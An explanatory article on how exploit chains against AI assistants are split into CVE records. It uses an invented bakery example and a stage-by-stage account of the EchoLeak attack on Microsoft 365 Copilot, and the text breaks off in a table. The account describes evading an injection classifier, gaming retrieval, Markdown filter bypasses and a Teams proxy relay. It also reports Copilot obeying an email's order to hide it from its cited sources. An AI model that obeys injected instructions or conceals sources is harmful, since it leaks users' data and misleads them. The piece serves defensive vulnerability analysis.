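# How AI agent exploit chains are split into reportable vulnerabilities

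## How an AI assistant leaks data and how vulnerabilities are recorded

An AI assistant is a program that connects a large language model to a person's mail, files, calendar or web browser to answer questions about them and carry out tasks. Attackers can use that access to harm the user without breaking into anything. In the usual attack, someone sends the user an ordinary-looking email containing instructions, the assistant reads and follows them, and private data leaks through a routine feature such as image loading. Security researchers call this an exploit chain, a sequence of steps that together cause harm that no single step would cause alone.

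The software industry records each security flaw separately, with an identifier, a description and usually a severity score. Security teams use these records to decide what to fix first. The system developed around flaws that have a specific place in the code. But a data theft through an AI assistant can involve several companies' products, and it depends on a tendency of language models that engineers have reduced but don't know how to reliably remove.

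### One stream of text

A language model processes text as tokens, short fragments represented as numbers. It writes an answer by computing a likely next token from the sequence of tokens so far, appending it and repeating. Anything the answer should take into account has to be in that sequence.

The integrator, the company that builds the assistant around the model, starts the model's input with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions on what the assistant is for and how it should behave. The user's request follows. The integrator's software may then add documents found by a search and the results of tools, which are functions such as reading the inbox or fetching a web page. OpenAI publishes a small code package, openai-harmony, that assembles this input for its open-weight models. It converts the system, developer and user messages into a single list of tokens.

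Markers in the list show where each message begins and who is supposed to have written it. But the markers are tokens too, and the model gives them weight only because it was trained to. The labels can also group different sources together. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents an interface that sends tool results to the model in "user" messages, alongside whatever the person typed, though each result has its own labelled block.

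Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which somebody with no access to an AI assistant plants instructions in material that the assistant will later read. In an example from David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a job candidate hides an instruction to approve the application in a CV, and a recruiter's CV-scoring tool may act on it as if the recruiter had written it. SQL injection is a similar attack, in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries did much to make it rare, because they make the database treat a visitor's input as data whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C argued that current language models enforce no such boundary between commands and content. They only predict the next token, so the problem may never have a complete fix.

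The model's output is also text. Some of it goes to the screen. Chat windows commonly interpret Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to turn plain text into headings, links or images, so if the model writes the address of an image, the window may fetch it. The rest of the output becomes tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes these as a contract in which the model runs nothing itself. It emits a structured request, ordinary software carries the request out, and the result returns to the conversation. The model therefore cannot send data anywhere on its own. A company's program has to send it, and a programmer can add a check there.

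### Four stages of a theft

In this invented example, Dana owns a bakery and uses an assistant with access to the bakery's mailbox, which contains an email from the alarm company with the code that switches off the alarm. A burglar who wants the code sends Dana an email that looks like a flour supplier's price list. Below the prices, in white text on a white background, the burglar has written instructions for the assistant to find the alarm code and end its summary with an image whose web address contains the code. Dana then asks the assistant to summarise the inbox.

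The software fetches the new messages, including the price list, and adds them to the sequence. The model requests a search of older mail, receives the alarm company's message, and writes a good summary with a picture address at the bottom. The chat window then requests the picture from the burglar's server. That request includes the picture's address, which contains the code, so the server records the code in its log. Dana sees the summary and perhaps a blank square, without having clicked anything.

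The theft has four stages. The injected content is the hidden paragraph. Compliance is the model acting on that paragraph as if Dana had typed it. Tool permission is whatever the assistant can read or do on Dana's behalf. Here it could search the whole mailbox, although Monday's request needed only the new messages. The exfiltration channel is how the data reaches the attacker, in this case through a picture address that the chat window fetches automatically.

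Removing any one of these would keep the alarm code from the burglar, but each fix leaves Dana with a different risk. If the window stops loading pictures from unknown sites, the model will still follow instructions hidden in a price list, and next week's could tell it to leave an invoice out of the summary. If the assistant can read only the past day's mail, it can't reach the alarm code, but it can still leak anything that arrived that day. A mail filter that catches this hidden paragraph does nothing about the next one if it is worded differently. If the model ignores the paragraph, the picture is harmless this time, but the window will still load pictures from unknown sites.

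### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes when an attacker can steal data through an agent, meaning a model that uses tools. The agent is vulnerable when three things are true at once: it can read private data, it processes untrusted content, which an attacker may have written, and it can send information to the outside world. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, had by then collected dozens of examples, including attacks on ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

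In Willison's trifecta, untrusted content is the source of injected content, access to private data is a matter of tool permission, and external communication is the exfiltration channel. The trifecta leaves out compliance because Willison assumes that models will follow instructions in whatever they read, often enough that nobody can rely on a prompt telling them to ignore instructions from strangers. People choosing tools can use the trifecta to check a set-up before anything goes wrong, without knowing anything about the model. Working out afterwards whose product failed also requires the fourth stage, compliance, because it is the only one that happens inside the model.

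A real case similar to Dana's came to light in January 2026. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes an attack on Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, an instruction in one untrusted email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's Google Form. The data was again sent through an image address. Superhuman had a content security policy, a browser rule that lists the sites from which a page may load images and other resources. The list included the Google address that hosts forms, and Google Forms stores data sent in the kind of request a browser makes to load an image. Superhuman issued a fix.

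One tool can supply several stages. Willison's example is GitHub's connector for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect tools to assistants. It could read public issues, which an attacker can file, and private code. It could also leak that code by opening pull requests, which are proposals to change code.

It may not stay safe to assume that a model will follow injected instructions. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 indirect injection scenarios on coding agents, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode. That mode blocks actions it classes as dangerous instead of asking the user to approve each one. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reported the result in August 2026 and wanted more independent confirmation. A few weeks earlier, Ayush Paul had extracted a user's name, home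 city and employer from the ordinary Claude chat app by luring its web tool through a series of pages whose addresses spelled out the answers letter by letter. The two results concern different products. The Trajectory Labs result is good news for people who use Claude Code in auto mode, but it is weak evidence about a mail assistant that has no such filter on its actions.

### From weakness to CVE ID

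Suppose a web shop passes whatever a visitor types in the search box straight to its database. This type of mistake, known as SQL injection, is a weakness. The particular mistake in version 4 of one shop program is a vulnerability. The text a thief types to extract the customer list is an exploit. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) assigns numbers to weaknesses, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities.

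The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also includes conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. This wording suits AI assistants better than the CVE Program's 2021 glossary, *Terminology*, which mentioned only a flaw in a component resulting from a weakness. A data leak through a language model may involve no faulty line of code, but it does involve behaviour that breaks an unwritten rule, such as that text in a supplier's price list should not make the assistant search the user's mailbox. The 2026 rules also forbid anyone to decide whether to assign an identifier solely because the technology is AI.

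A CVE ID publicly identifies one vulnerability. The CVE Record attached to it names at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw, preferably as a CWE entry. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the IDs and publish the records. They include software vendors, open-source projects, research firms and national response teams. There were more than 460 CNAs in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025), a report on the US cybersecurity agency. The CNA with the most appropriate scope must have the first opportunity to assign an ID, and that is often the product's supplier. So when a researcher reports a flaw in an assistant, the assistant's maker may well be the first to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. The researcher can dispute the decision. Once the flaw is public, if the CNA refuses to assign an ID or does not respond for 72 hours, the question passes to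 a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs.

CWE's terms for combined flaws do not quite match the way people talk about AI attacks. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the list, defines a chain as a sequence in which one weakness directly creates the conditions for the next. In a composite, several weaknesses must be present at once, and removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. Dana's theft is closer to a composite, because the assistant could search the whole mailbox before the price list arrived, though people still use "chain" loosely for such attacks.

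Most records also carry a severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, based on factors such as the attack's complexity and the privileges the attacker needs beforehand. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, used to add its own score to every record. Since April 2026, it has not routinely done so when the CNA has supplied one (NIST, 2026), which leaves more of the scoring to vendors.

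Companies also offer bug bounties, which IBM's *What is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures)?* defines as rewards for finding vulnerabilities and reporting them responsibly. Each company sets its own terms, and it can pay for a report that never gets a CVE ID or assign an ID and pay nothing.

### Who counts, and why

Security professionals use CVE records to make sure they are discussing the same flaw and to coordinate ranking and fixing it, according to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*. The National Vulnerability Database lists the same records, and NIST adds details, such as which products a flaw affects, to the ones it prioritizes.

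Defenders have to assess every extra record, and the total for 2026 passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 17,223 for November alone, up from 3,009 a year earlier. Too few records also cause problems, because a single entry for a chain can hide that a second product needs a fix too.

Vendors care how many vulnerability records their products have because outsiders may read a long list as a sign of an unsafe product. But the length of the list depends heavily on reporting habits. For example, Linux became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) in February 2024 and then assigned IDs for thousands of bug fixes, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025.

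Researchers get public credit through vulnerability records, and if a bounty programme pays per flaw, splitting a chain can raise the payment. They can also get nothing, as happened to Paul because Anthropic said it had already found the flaw internally.

A CVE record also doesn't prove that a flaw exists. The security firm JFrog found that 54 of 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository described flaws that AI had made up. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that they had still reached the US government's database.

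The theft of Dana's alarm code could be recorded as anything from no vulnerabilities to several. One company may have trained the model that followed the instructions in the price list, another may have given the assistant access to the whole mailbox, and a third may have written the chat window that loaded the picture. Roughly speaking, the CVE rules count flaws as separate if each can be fixed without fixing the others. If Dana's chat window stopped loading strangers' pictures, the alarm code would be safe, but the model would still follow instructions in the next price list. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that got past several separate defences, was recorded as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes it as the same kind of data theft that had already affected a dozen other products.

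## EchoLeak taken apart stage by stage

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's own material. It searches the mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats that the employee can open, then adds the passages that look relevant to the model's input along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders can't talk to Copilot, but they can email an employee, and the search covers email.

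Aim Security, an AI security startup, spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot and found the attack it named EchoLeak. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) gives the timeline according to Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, further security issues turned up in May, and Aim held back its research until Microsoft had finished. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, dates the final fix on Microsoft's servers to May. Microsoft's advisory and Aim's research both came out on 11 June. Gruss called five months "on the (very) high side" and said part of the delay came from finding the right Microsoft teams and explaining a new type of flaw to them.

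Most of what outsiders know about the mechanism comes from Aim's own write-up, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Reddy and Gujral worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack. Microsoft's advisory confirms the flaw but not the individual steps of the attack.

### Getting the email read

Copilot's first defence was a classifier, a separate model meant to detect and block injected instructions in incoming text before the main model reads them. Microsoft calls this kind of attack XPIA, for cross-prompt injection attack. Reddy and Gujral think the classifier would have flagged a crude email that greeted Copilot by name and told it to ignore its previous instructions. It let through Aim's email, which was written to the employee like a request from one person to another and never mentioned Copilot or AI.

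Ravia blames a shortage of training data. Good collections of real injections are scarce, and an attacker can vary the topic, tone and language endlessly. Ordinary business mail is also full of instructions, a problem that more data may not solve. A request to collect some documents can be harmless when a person reads it but dangerous when a model with access to the files does. Microsoft, which owned this component, classes such detectors as probabilistic (Microsoft, 2025), meaning they make an attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out.

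Copilot's search then had to retrieve the email when the employee asked a question. Microsoft has not published how the search works, so Ravia assumes a common design in which software represents each passage as a point, with texts on similar subjects close together, and picks the passages nearest to the question. A short email occupies one point, and few questions would be near it. Aim therefore sent one long email that the search would cut into pieces. Each piece had a heading on something employees ask about, such as onboarding or leave of absence, followed by the same instructions.

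Aim also considered making random changes to the characters in a text, which might move the copies apart in that space while leaving them readable to the model. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the score for "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". Aim couldn't tune this method without knowing which embedding model Copilot's search used, and the plain headings were enough.

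"Zero-click" therefore means that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, but they still have to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. In Aim's demonstration video, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the victim asks about a subject that the attacker's email mentions. Ravia reports that the headings worked for various topics but gives no success rate.

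The control at this step was the employee's own access rights. Microsoft says in its documentation that Copilot can read only what the user can read, and presents this as a limit on what an injection can reach. The limit held during EchoLeak, but the employee had permission to open both the stranger's email and the confidential files, and Copilot put them in the same input.

Aim has given two answers on whether customers could have prevented the attack by changing their settings. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented it. Aim Security's announcement page, *EchoLeak*, attributes the problem to the default configuration and adds that organisations can set Copilot to exclude external emails. The two statements may describe different months. Ferreira (2025), in *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat*, reproduces a Microsoft roadmap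 entry from 15 April 2025 that announced such a setting, with a preview due in May.

### What the model did

Once the email was in its input, the model followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information it could see and build a web address containing it. Ravia identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4, which Microsoft hosted. This is the only step where a company other than Microsoft had made part of the component that failed.

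The attacker could steal anything in the model's input at that moment, including the chat history, any files the search had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. None of the guardrails that Ravia lists as bypassed separated the email from the private files once both were in the model's input.

Ravia calls this behaviour an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Willison saw no need for a new term, since models have never been able to take account of where their tokens came from. Ravia argues that a narrower term can help people design defences. Programmers already used "buffer overflow" for a program writing past the end of its allotted memory, but the term "stack overflow" helped them devise a specific protection against that kind of overflow. That is a fair point, but Aim sells guardrails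 against scope violations, so it also has a commercial reason to want the category.

### Getting the data out

At this point the private data was in an answer on the employee's screen. Copilot had a filter that removed external hyperlinks from answers, which should have kept the attacker's address away from the user. But the filter removed only the more common of Markdown's two hyperlink notations, in which the address comes straight after the clickable words. The chat window also rendered the reference style, in which the clickable words carry a label and the address appears elsewhere in the text next to the same label.

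This is an ordinary programming mistake, in which two parts of one product parsed the same text differently. Microsoft owned both parts, and a programmer could correct the filter without changing the model. At this stage, the attacker would receive the data only if the employee clicked the link.

Images removed the need for a click, as in the theft of Dana's alarm code. Markdown images also have a reference style, and the filter missed that too. The browser then applied Copilot's content security policy and refused to load an image from the attacker's site. Ravia prints the policy's list of permitted image sources, which has 29 different entries. Most are Microsoft services, and some entries cover every site under a domain.

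Aim searched the list for a service that would forward a request. SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, had a function for embedding outside content that would fetch an address the attacker chose. It worked only if the employee had connected to the attacker's SharePoint site and accepted an invitation to view it, which few employees would do for an unfamiliar site.

Teams offered a better route for getting the data out. When somebody posts a web address in a Teams chat, Teams shows a small preview, and a Microsoft service fetches the image for it. A June 2025 reply in Microsoft's developer forum, *Unable to load images in Link Unfurling Card* (2025), describes the service as a proxy that retrieves and caches external images. Aim put the attacker's address, with the private data in it, inside a request to this service. The browser allowed the request because it went to Teams.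 The service then requested the attacker's address, which recorded the data in the attacker's server log.

Willison described the Teams address as an open redirect, a page that sends the visitor's browser on to any other address. Reddy and Gujral describe a fetch by Microsoft's own server. Ravia's account, in which a browser expecting an image would not follow redirects, fits theirs better. A company watching its own network could miss a server-side fetch, because the employee's computer may have contacted only Microsoft.

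According to the forum reply, the preview service rejects returned files that aren't labeled as images. That check could not have prevented the theft, because the data had already left in the request.

Microsoft owned both the allowlist and the preview service, but they belonged to different products. The allowlist admitted images from Teams and the Teams service fetched outside images, both as intended. The mistake was letting text written by the model determine which address the service fetched.

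The email also asked its "recipient" never to mention it, giving compliance as the reason. Copilot normally cites the sources of an answer, but this time it left out the malicious email. The theft would have worked without this step, but the employee would have been more likely to notice the strange source.

### The two chains

Aim reported several chains to Microsoft. The one-click and zero-click versions begin identically and differ in the channel.

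- One click: the email passes the classifier → the search retrieves it → the model writes private data into an address → a reference-style hyperlink survives the filter → the employee clicks it.
- Zero clicks: the email passes the classifier → the search retrieves it → the model writes private data into an address → a reference-style image survives the filter → the browser asks the Teams service for it → the Teams service contacts the attacker's server.

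The one-click chain does not need Teams, because the list of permitted image sources doesn't stop a person from following a hyperlink. If Microsoft had fixed only the preview service, an employee's click would still have leaked the data. A filter that understood reference-style Markdown would have stopped both chains, until someone found another notation it missed.

The one-click chain also resembles an earlier attack on the same product. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and put what it found into a clickable hyperlink in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed it that July, and six months later Aim reported another way to get data out through a hyperlink.

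### The steps in a table

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, including one for applications built on language models. Reddy and Gujral assigned a category from the 2023 edition of that list to each step of EchoLeak. They used the same category for the model writing the address and the hyperlink filter failing, so it appears in two rows below.

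| Step | Stage | Defence bypassed | OWASP category | Harm on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email worded for a human reader | Injected content | Injection classifier | LLM01 Prompt Injection | No. It is text in a mailbox. |
| Copilot retrieves it beside private files | Tool permission | None. Access rights worked as designed. | LLM08 Excessive Agency | No. The user may read both. |
| Model writes private data into an address | Compliance | None reported | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | No leak yet, but a spoiled answer |
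| Reference-style hyperlink appears in the answer | Exfiltration channel | Hyperlink filter | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | Little. It could show a phishing address. |
| Reference-style image makes the fetch automatic | Exfiltration channel | The same filter | LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure | No. The browser blocks the attacker's site. |
| Teams service relays the request | Exfiltration channel | Content security policy | LLM02 and LLM06 | No. Fetching outside images is its purpose. |
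| Answer leaves out the email | Compliance | References to sources | LLM09 Overreliance, possibly with LLM02 | No. It hides the cause. |

Ravia classified the whole chain under OWASP's LLM01, LLM02 and LLM04, and considered LLM01, prompt injection, the best fit. These numbers are hard to compare with the labels in the table because OWASP renumbered its list for 2025 and Ravia does not say which edition they come from. LLM02, for example, was insecure output handling in 2023 and became sensitive information disclosure in 2025.

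People also count the parts of EchoLeak differently. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists four, which correspond to the four stages: the email, Copilot's access to organisational content, instruction following, and an outbound path. Ravia counts "three distinct vulnerabilities" in the main chain and sums up the SharePoint version as prompt injection, then the image filter bypass and the content security policy bypass. That count leaves out retrieval, which makes sense for a list of vulnerabilities, since Microsoft built Copilot to retrieve content.

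### One record

Microsoft, acting as its own CVE Numbering Authority, recorded the chain under one CVE ID, although the filter and the Teams relay look like flaws that it could have fixed separately. According to GCVE's copy of the full record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the ID was reserved on 9 April 2025, around the time of the first attempted fix, and published on 11 June. The record lists only Microsoft 365 Copilot as affected, not Teams. Its description is one sentence about "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3, and the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

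The record's weakness category has since changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still shows CWE-77, command injection. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) logs the 20 February 2026 change to CWE-74, a broader category for failing to neutralise special elements in text that another component will use. Both categories concern the injection. The record doesn't mention reference-style Markdown or preview services, the details that someone building a similar assistant would most want to check.

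In its account of its defences, Microsoft says it treats an indirect prompt injection as a vulnerability only when the injection has a security impact, such as data theft or an action the user didn't intend. This helps to explain the single entry. By that test, the email and the model following its instructions became a vulnerability when the data could get out.

exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's advisory, which says that the company has already fully mitigated the flaw, that users don't need to take any action, and that it issued the CVE for transparency. The advisory also lists the flaw as not exploited. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers had no update to install and no version number to compare before and after the fix.

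### What is known of the fix

Microsoft told Goldman that it had updated its products to mitigate the issue and was adding further "defense-in-depth measures". Neither that statement nor the advisory identifies the component that changed. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip reference-style hyperlinks and embedded images from incoming external content, and options to keep Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. But they describe the second change only as reported and cite no source for either, so it remains uncertain which stage Microsoft repaired.

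Their ranking of defences is also less firm than it looks. They say that a strict content security policy can stop the zero-click theft and that tagging external text for the model cannot, but elsewhere they write that a hard separation of trusted and untrusted text could have blocked EchoLeak. They mention "our tests" in one passage but say in their limitations section that they ran no experiments, so the ranking is best read as reasoning about the design.

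A control at the retrieval step reached customers much later. In July 2026, Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) described a rule in public preview that stops Copilot from using email from outside the organisation in its answers. General availability was due in late January 2027, two years after Aim's report. According to Microsoft's notice, reproduced in itelio's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, the rule is off by default and an administrator has to configure it.

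Aim's email would have been kept out of the model's input whatever its wording, because the rule depends on the sender's domain. The rule also removes a lot of email that employees want. In a test by Office 365 IT Pros, Copilot could no longer find a message from Google about payments that was still in the inbox. The rule applies to messages already in the mailbox, so Copilot may suddenly answer the same question differently, and it treats mail from a sister company on a separate Microsoft 365 account as external. The site suggests limiting the rule to people whom attackers are likely to target, such as executives.

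## When stages of one chain get separate CVE IDs

Microsoft had a lot of freedom when it recorded EchoLeak under a single CVE ID. The CVE Program's operational rules let CNAs such as Microsoft decide how many vulnerabilities to count, and even how to interpret "Independently Fixable", the main test for counting them.

A CNA first determines whether a vulnerability exists and how far it extends, then decides how many IDs to assign. Most of the rules on counting are recommendations (SHOULD) rather than obligations (MUST). Applying version 4.2.0 of the rules to EchoLeak is hypothetical, because that version took effect in August 2026 and rule changes do not affect existing IDs. But the revision history, which starts in 2024, lists no change to the way CNAs count, so Microsoft would face much the same choice today.

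### Which steps qualify

Under rule 4.1.2, CNAs should not treat a condition or behaviour as a vulnerability if it leads to no security impact. Security impacts include giving an attacker more access, making a system less available and breaching security policy in some other way. Most of EchoLeak's steps have no such impact on their own, including the email arriving, the assistant retrieving it alongside the employee's files and the Teams service fetching an outside image.

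The model's compliance with the hidden instructions is harder to classify. When Copilot wrote private data into a web address, the data was still only on the employee's screen, so the attacker had not gained access to it. But the attacker had decided part of what the answer contained, which is a loss of integrity. If the hidden instructions had changed a supplier's bank details in a summary, the employee might have paid the wrong account without any data leaving the company. A CNA could reasonably count that loss of integrity as an impact.

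Under Rule 4.1.6, CNAs should not normally treat the ability to bypass an inherently imperfect detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability. For example, nobody expects a CVE ID when a spam filter misses a message. Copilot's injection classifier is similar, and Microsoft calls such detectors probabilistic. So Aim's email probably did not exploit a vulnerability in the classifier.

The rule has exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific vulnerabilities in someone's implementation of a technique. Copilot's hyperlink filter fits the second exception because an ordinary programming mistake made it miss reference-style Markdown. Two defences in the same chain therefore get opposite results under the rule.

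Microsoft's classifier does not seem "fundamentally ineffective", as the first exception requires. The rule sets no threshold for that phrase, but Reddy and Gujral think the classifier would have caught a cruder email, and a detector that stops some attacks is partly effective. Someone could still argue that the exception applies because no classifier can reliably recognise hostile instructions. If CNAs accepted that argument, every product with such a detector would also have a vulnerability.

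Copilot's default settings might also count as a vulnerability. Under rule 4.1.3, CNAs should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, especially if the resulting behaviour is surprising or poorly documented, or if it allows direct exploitation. They may make an exception for defaults that are widely known and consistently well documented. Copilot searched email from outsiders by default, and Aim blamed the default configuration in its announcement. But Microsoft had documented that Copilot can read whatever the user can read. An administrator might have known that and still not realised that a stranger's email would end up in the same input as the company's files. CNAs might well disagree about whether these defaults qualify.

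Rule 4.2.3, which forbids deciding whether to assign a CVE ID by type of technology alone, covers cloud services as well as AI, and Copilot is both. Under the CVE Program's earlier *CVE Counting Rules*, last updated in January 2018, a flaw that existed only in an online service controlled by the vendor got no ID, so EchoLeak would have had no CVE record to split.

### Separate fixes, shared harm

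Under rules 4.1.9 and 4.2.11, CNAs should consider whether flaws are independently fixable and assign different IDs to those that are. According to the 2018 page, two bugs are independently fixable if someone could write a code fix for one alone, even if the vendor fixes both together.

By that test, EchoLeak's exfiltration channel had two independently fixable flaws. Microsoft could have updated the filter to detect reference-style hyperlinks. Separately, it could have limited the addresses that the Teams service would fetch, or removed that service from Copilot's list of permitted image sources. Retrieval could also be fixed on its own, as Microsoft showed in 2026 with the rule that keeps outside email out of Copilot's answers.

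The test of independent fixability is hard to apply to the model's compliance. If David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, there may never be a patch that repairs compliance alone. The lack of a patch is not a reason to refuse an ID, because under rule 4.2.7 CNAs should assign one whether or not a fix is available.

Under rule 4.1.10, CNAs should treat interdependent conditions that cause a vulnerability as one vulnerability, and under rule 4.2.15 they must not give separate IDs to vulnerabilities that are fully interdependent. The example in the rules is a buffer overflow that occurs only when an integer overflow occurs. Suppose a program multiplies a picture's width by its height to work out how much memory to reserve. If the result is too big for the variable that holds it, it wraps round to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory and writes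 the picture past the end of it. Correcting the multiplication removes both errors.

EchoLeak's flaws didn't depend on each other in that way. The filter ignored reference-style hyperlinks before Aim wrote its email, and the Teams service would have fetched outside images even if the filter had worked. They depended on each other only to cause the harm. The case for merging them largely depends on whether that makes them interdependent. Rule 4.1.10 is worded loosely enough to include conditions that are harmful only in combination. The example supports a narrower reading, in which one error produces the other, and so does the word "fully" in rule 4.2.15.

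If a CNA is uncertain whether two issues are independently fixable, rule 4.2.12 recommends a single ID. Rule 4.4.3 recommends assigning an ID when a CNA can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, so under the two rules a CNA in doubt will usually assign one ID.

### One, two or three IDs

The best precedent for a single ID is in the 2018 page. If a bug did not meet the test for a vulnerability, a CNA could combine it with others until they met it together. In the page's example, a permissions problem, a predictable file name and a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of events) together let an attacker plant a file that redirects the program to a different file. EchoLeak is similar, since it combined an email, a gap in a filter and an image service, none of which did much harm alone. The current rules no longer include the 2018 example, but they keep the impact test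 behind it.

Another argument for one ID is that customers had nothing to install, so a second record would have given thousands of security teams another entry to read and nothing to do about it. Microsoft also knew the code, while outsiders still don't know which component it changed, so an outsider who thinks the flaws could have been fixed separately is guessing.

The case for two IDs starts from Aim's one-click chain, where the filter gap had a security impact without the image service. Using the service removed the need for a click, giving the attacker more than the filter gap alone did. It also bypassed the content security policy, an explicit security policy, and the CVE definition includes conditions that allow someone to violate one.

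The second ID is easier to dispute than the first. Repairing the filter would have made the Teams service harmless again, at least until someone found another way to put an image in an answer. It is also unclear how many IDs to assign, because SharePoint could relay data too in some circumstances. A CNA could count the two relays as separate flaws, since Microsoft could change either product alone, or as one flaw in a list of trusted image sources that included both. The number of independently fixable flaws depends partly on how someone describes them.

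Ravia reaches a count of three by adding the prompt injection itself. The argument for a third record is that the injection remains after any repair to the channel. Copilot had already leaked data through a hyperlink in 2024, and a record of that flaw alone would not have warned anyone about EchoLeak. One objection is that nobody could close this record. Other assistants that read outside material would probably qualify for one too. It also isn't clear which company's product the record should name when the integrator buys the model from another company, though rule 4.2.14, on relying on another product's functions, may cover that situation.

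The rules as written seem to best support two IDs, one for the filter and one for the relay. A single ID is also permissible because of the recommendation for uncertain cases. A third ID, for the injection, is hard to defend while nobody can say what fixing it would involve.

The description in a record may also matter more than the number of IDs. A CNA may list several weakness types in one record, and should identify the vulnerable components in enough detail to distinguish the flaw from similar ones. Microsoft could have kept its single ID and still named the hyperlink filter and the Teams service in the record. A CNA can also split or merge records later. Splitting requires assigning new IDs, while merging requires rejecting the redundant ones, so starting with one ID leaves less to undo. If the first fix is incomplete, as Microsoft's was in April 2025, the CNA may keep the old ID or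 assign a new one under rule 4.2.8.

### Primary and resultant weaknesses

CWE's terms for chains apply to types of flaw. The weakness that starts a chain is primary, and a weakness that appears or becomes exploitable because of an earlier one is resultant. In the picture program, the integer overflow is primary and the buffer overflow is resultant.

The CWE entry closest to EchoLeak is CWE-1427, which MITRE published in November 2024. According to *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a copy of the entry hosted by Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, it covers products that use outside data to build a prompt so that the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. MITRE classes it as a type of command injection (CWE-77) that can occur on its own or result from another weakness.

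MITRE's entry describes two vulnerabilities as chains. In CVE-2023-32786, an attacker used prompt injection on a framework for building language model applications to make the service fetch data from any address the attacker chose. That second weakness is server-side request forgery (CWE-918). CVE-2024-5565 affected a library that turns questions into database queries and charts. Prompt injection made it run the attacker's Python code instead of the chart code, so the second weakness is code injection (CWE-94). Each chain has one CVE ID, and its second weakness is a type that existed long before language models.

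MITRE's advice on when to use CWE-1427 is less helpful for EchoLeak. MITRE says CNAs should check that the flaw involves improper neutralisation while the product generates the prompt. The root cause might be a different weakness if the main concern is that the product built its prompt from third-party sources it should not have trusted, as can happen with indirect prompt injection. Copilot's handling of Aim's email fits that second description fairly well. But MITRE also warns in the same entry that retrieval-augmented generation can bring in untrusted data, so a CNA could use the entry to support either choice.

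MITRE is also more optimistic about repairs than David C. Its entry rates sanitising user-controllable input as highly effective. In one worked example, MITRE adds instructions to a system prompt and describes the risk as significantly mitigated, though it warns that only thorough testing and continuous monitoring can confirm the result. If injection is a mistake that an application's developers can correct, it is independently fixable, and Ravia's third ID looks more reasonable. EchoLeak is evidence against this, since it's hard to see what a sanitiser would have removed from Aim's email.

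### What CNAs have recorded

GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 CVE records that use CWE-1427. Several describe a whole chain under one ID. The table includes four of these and two records for one product that share the later part of a chain.

| CVE ID | Product | What the description covers | Weakness types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab | Prompt injection → contents of a private issue leak | CWE-1427 |
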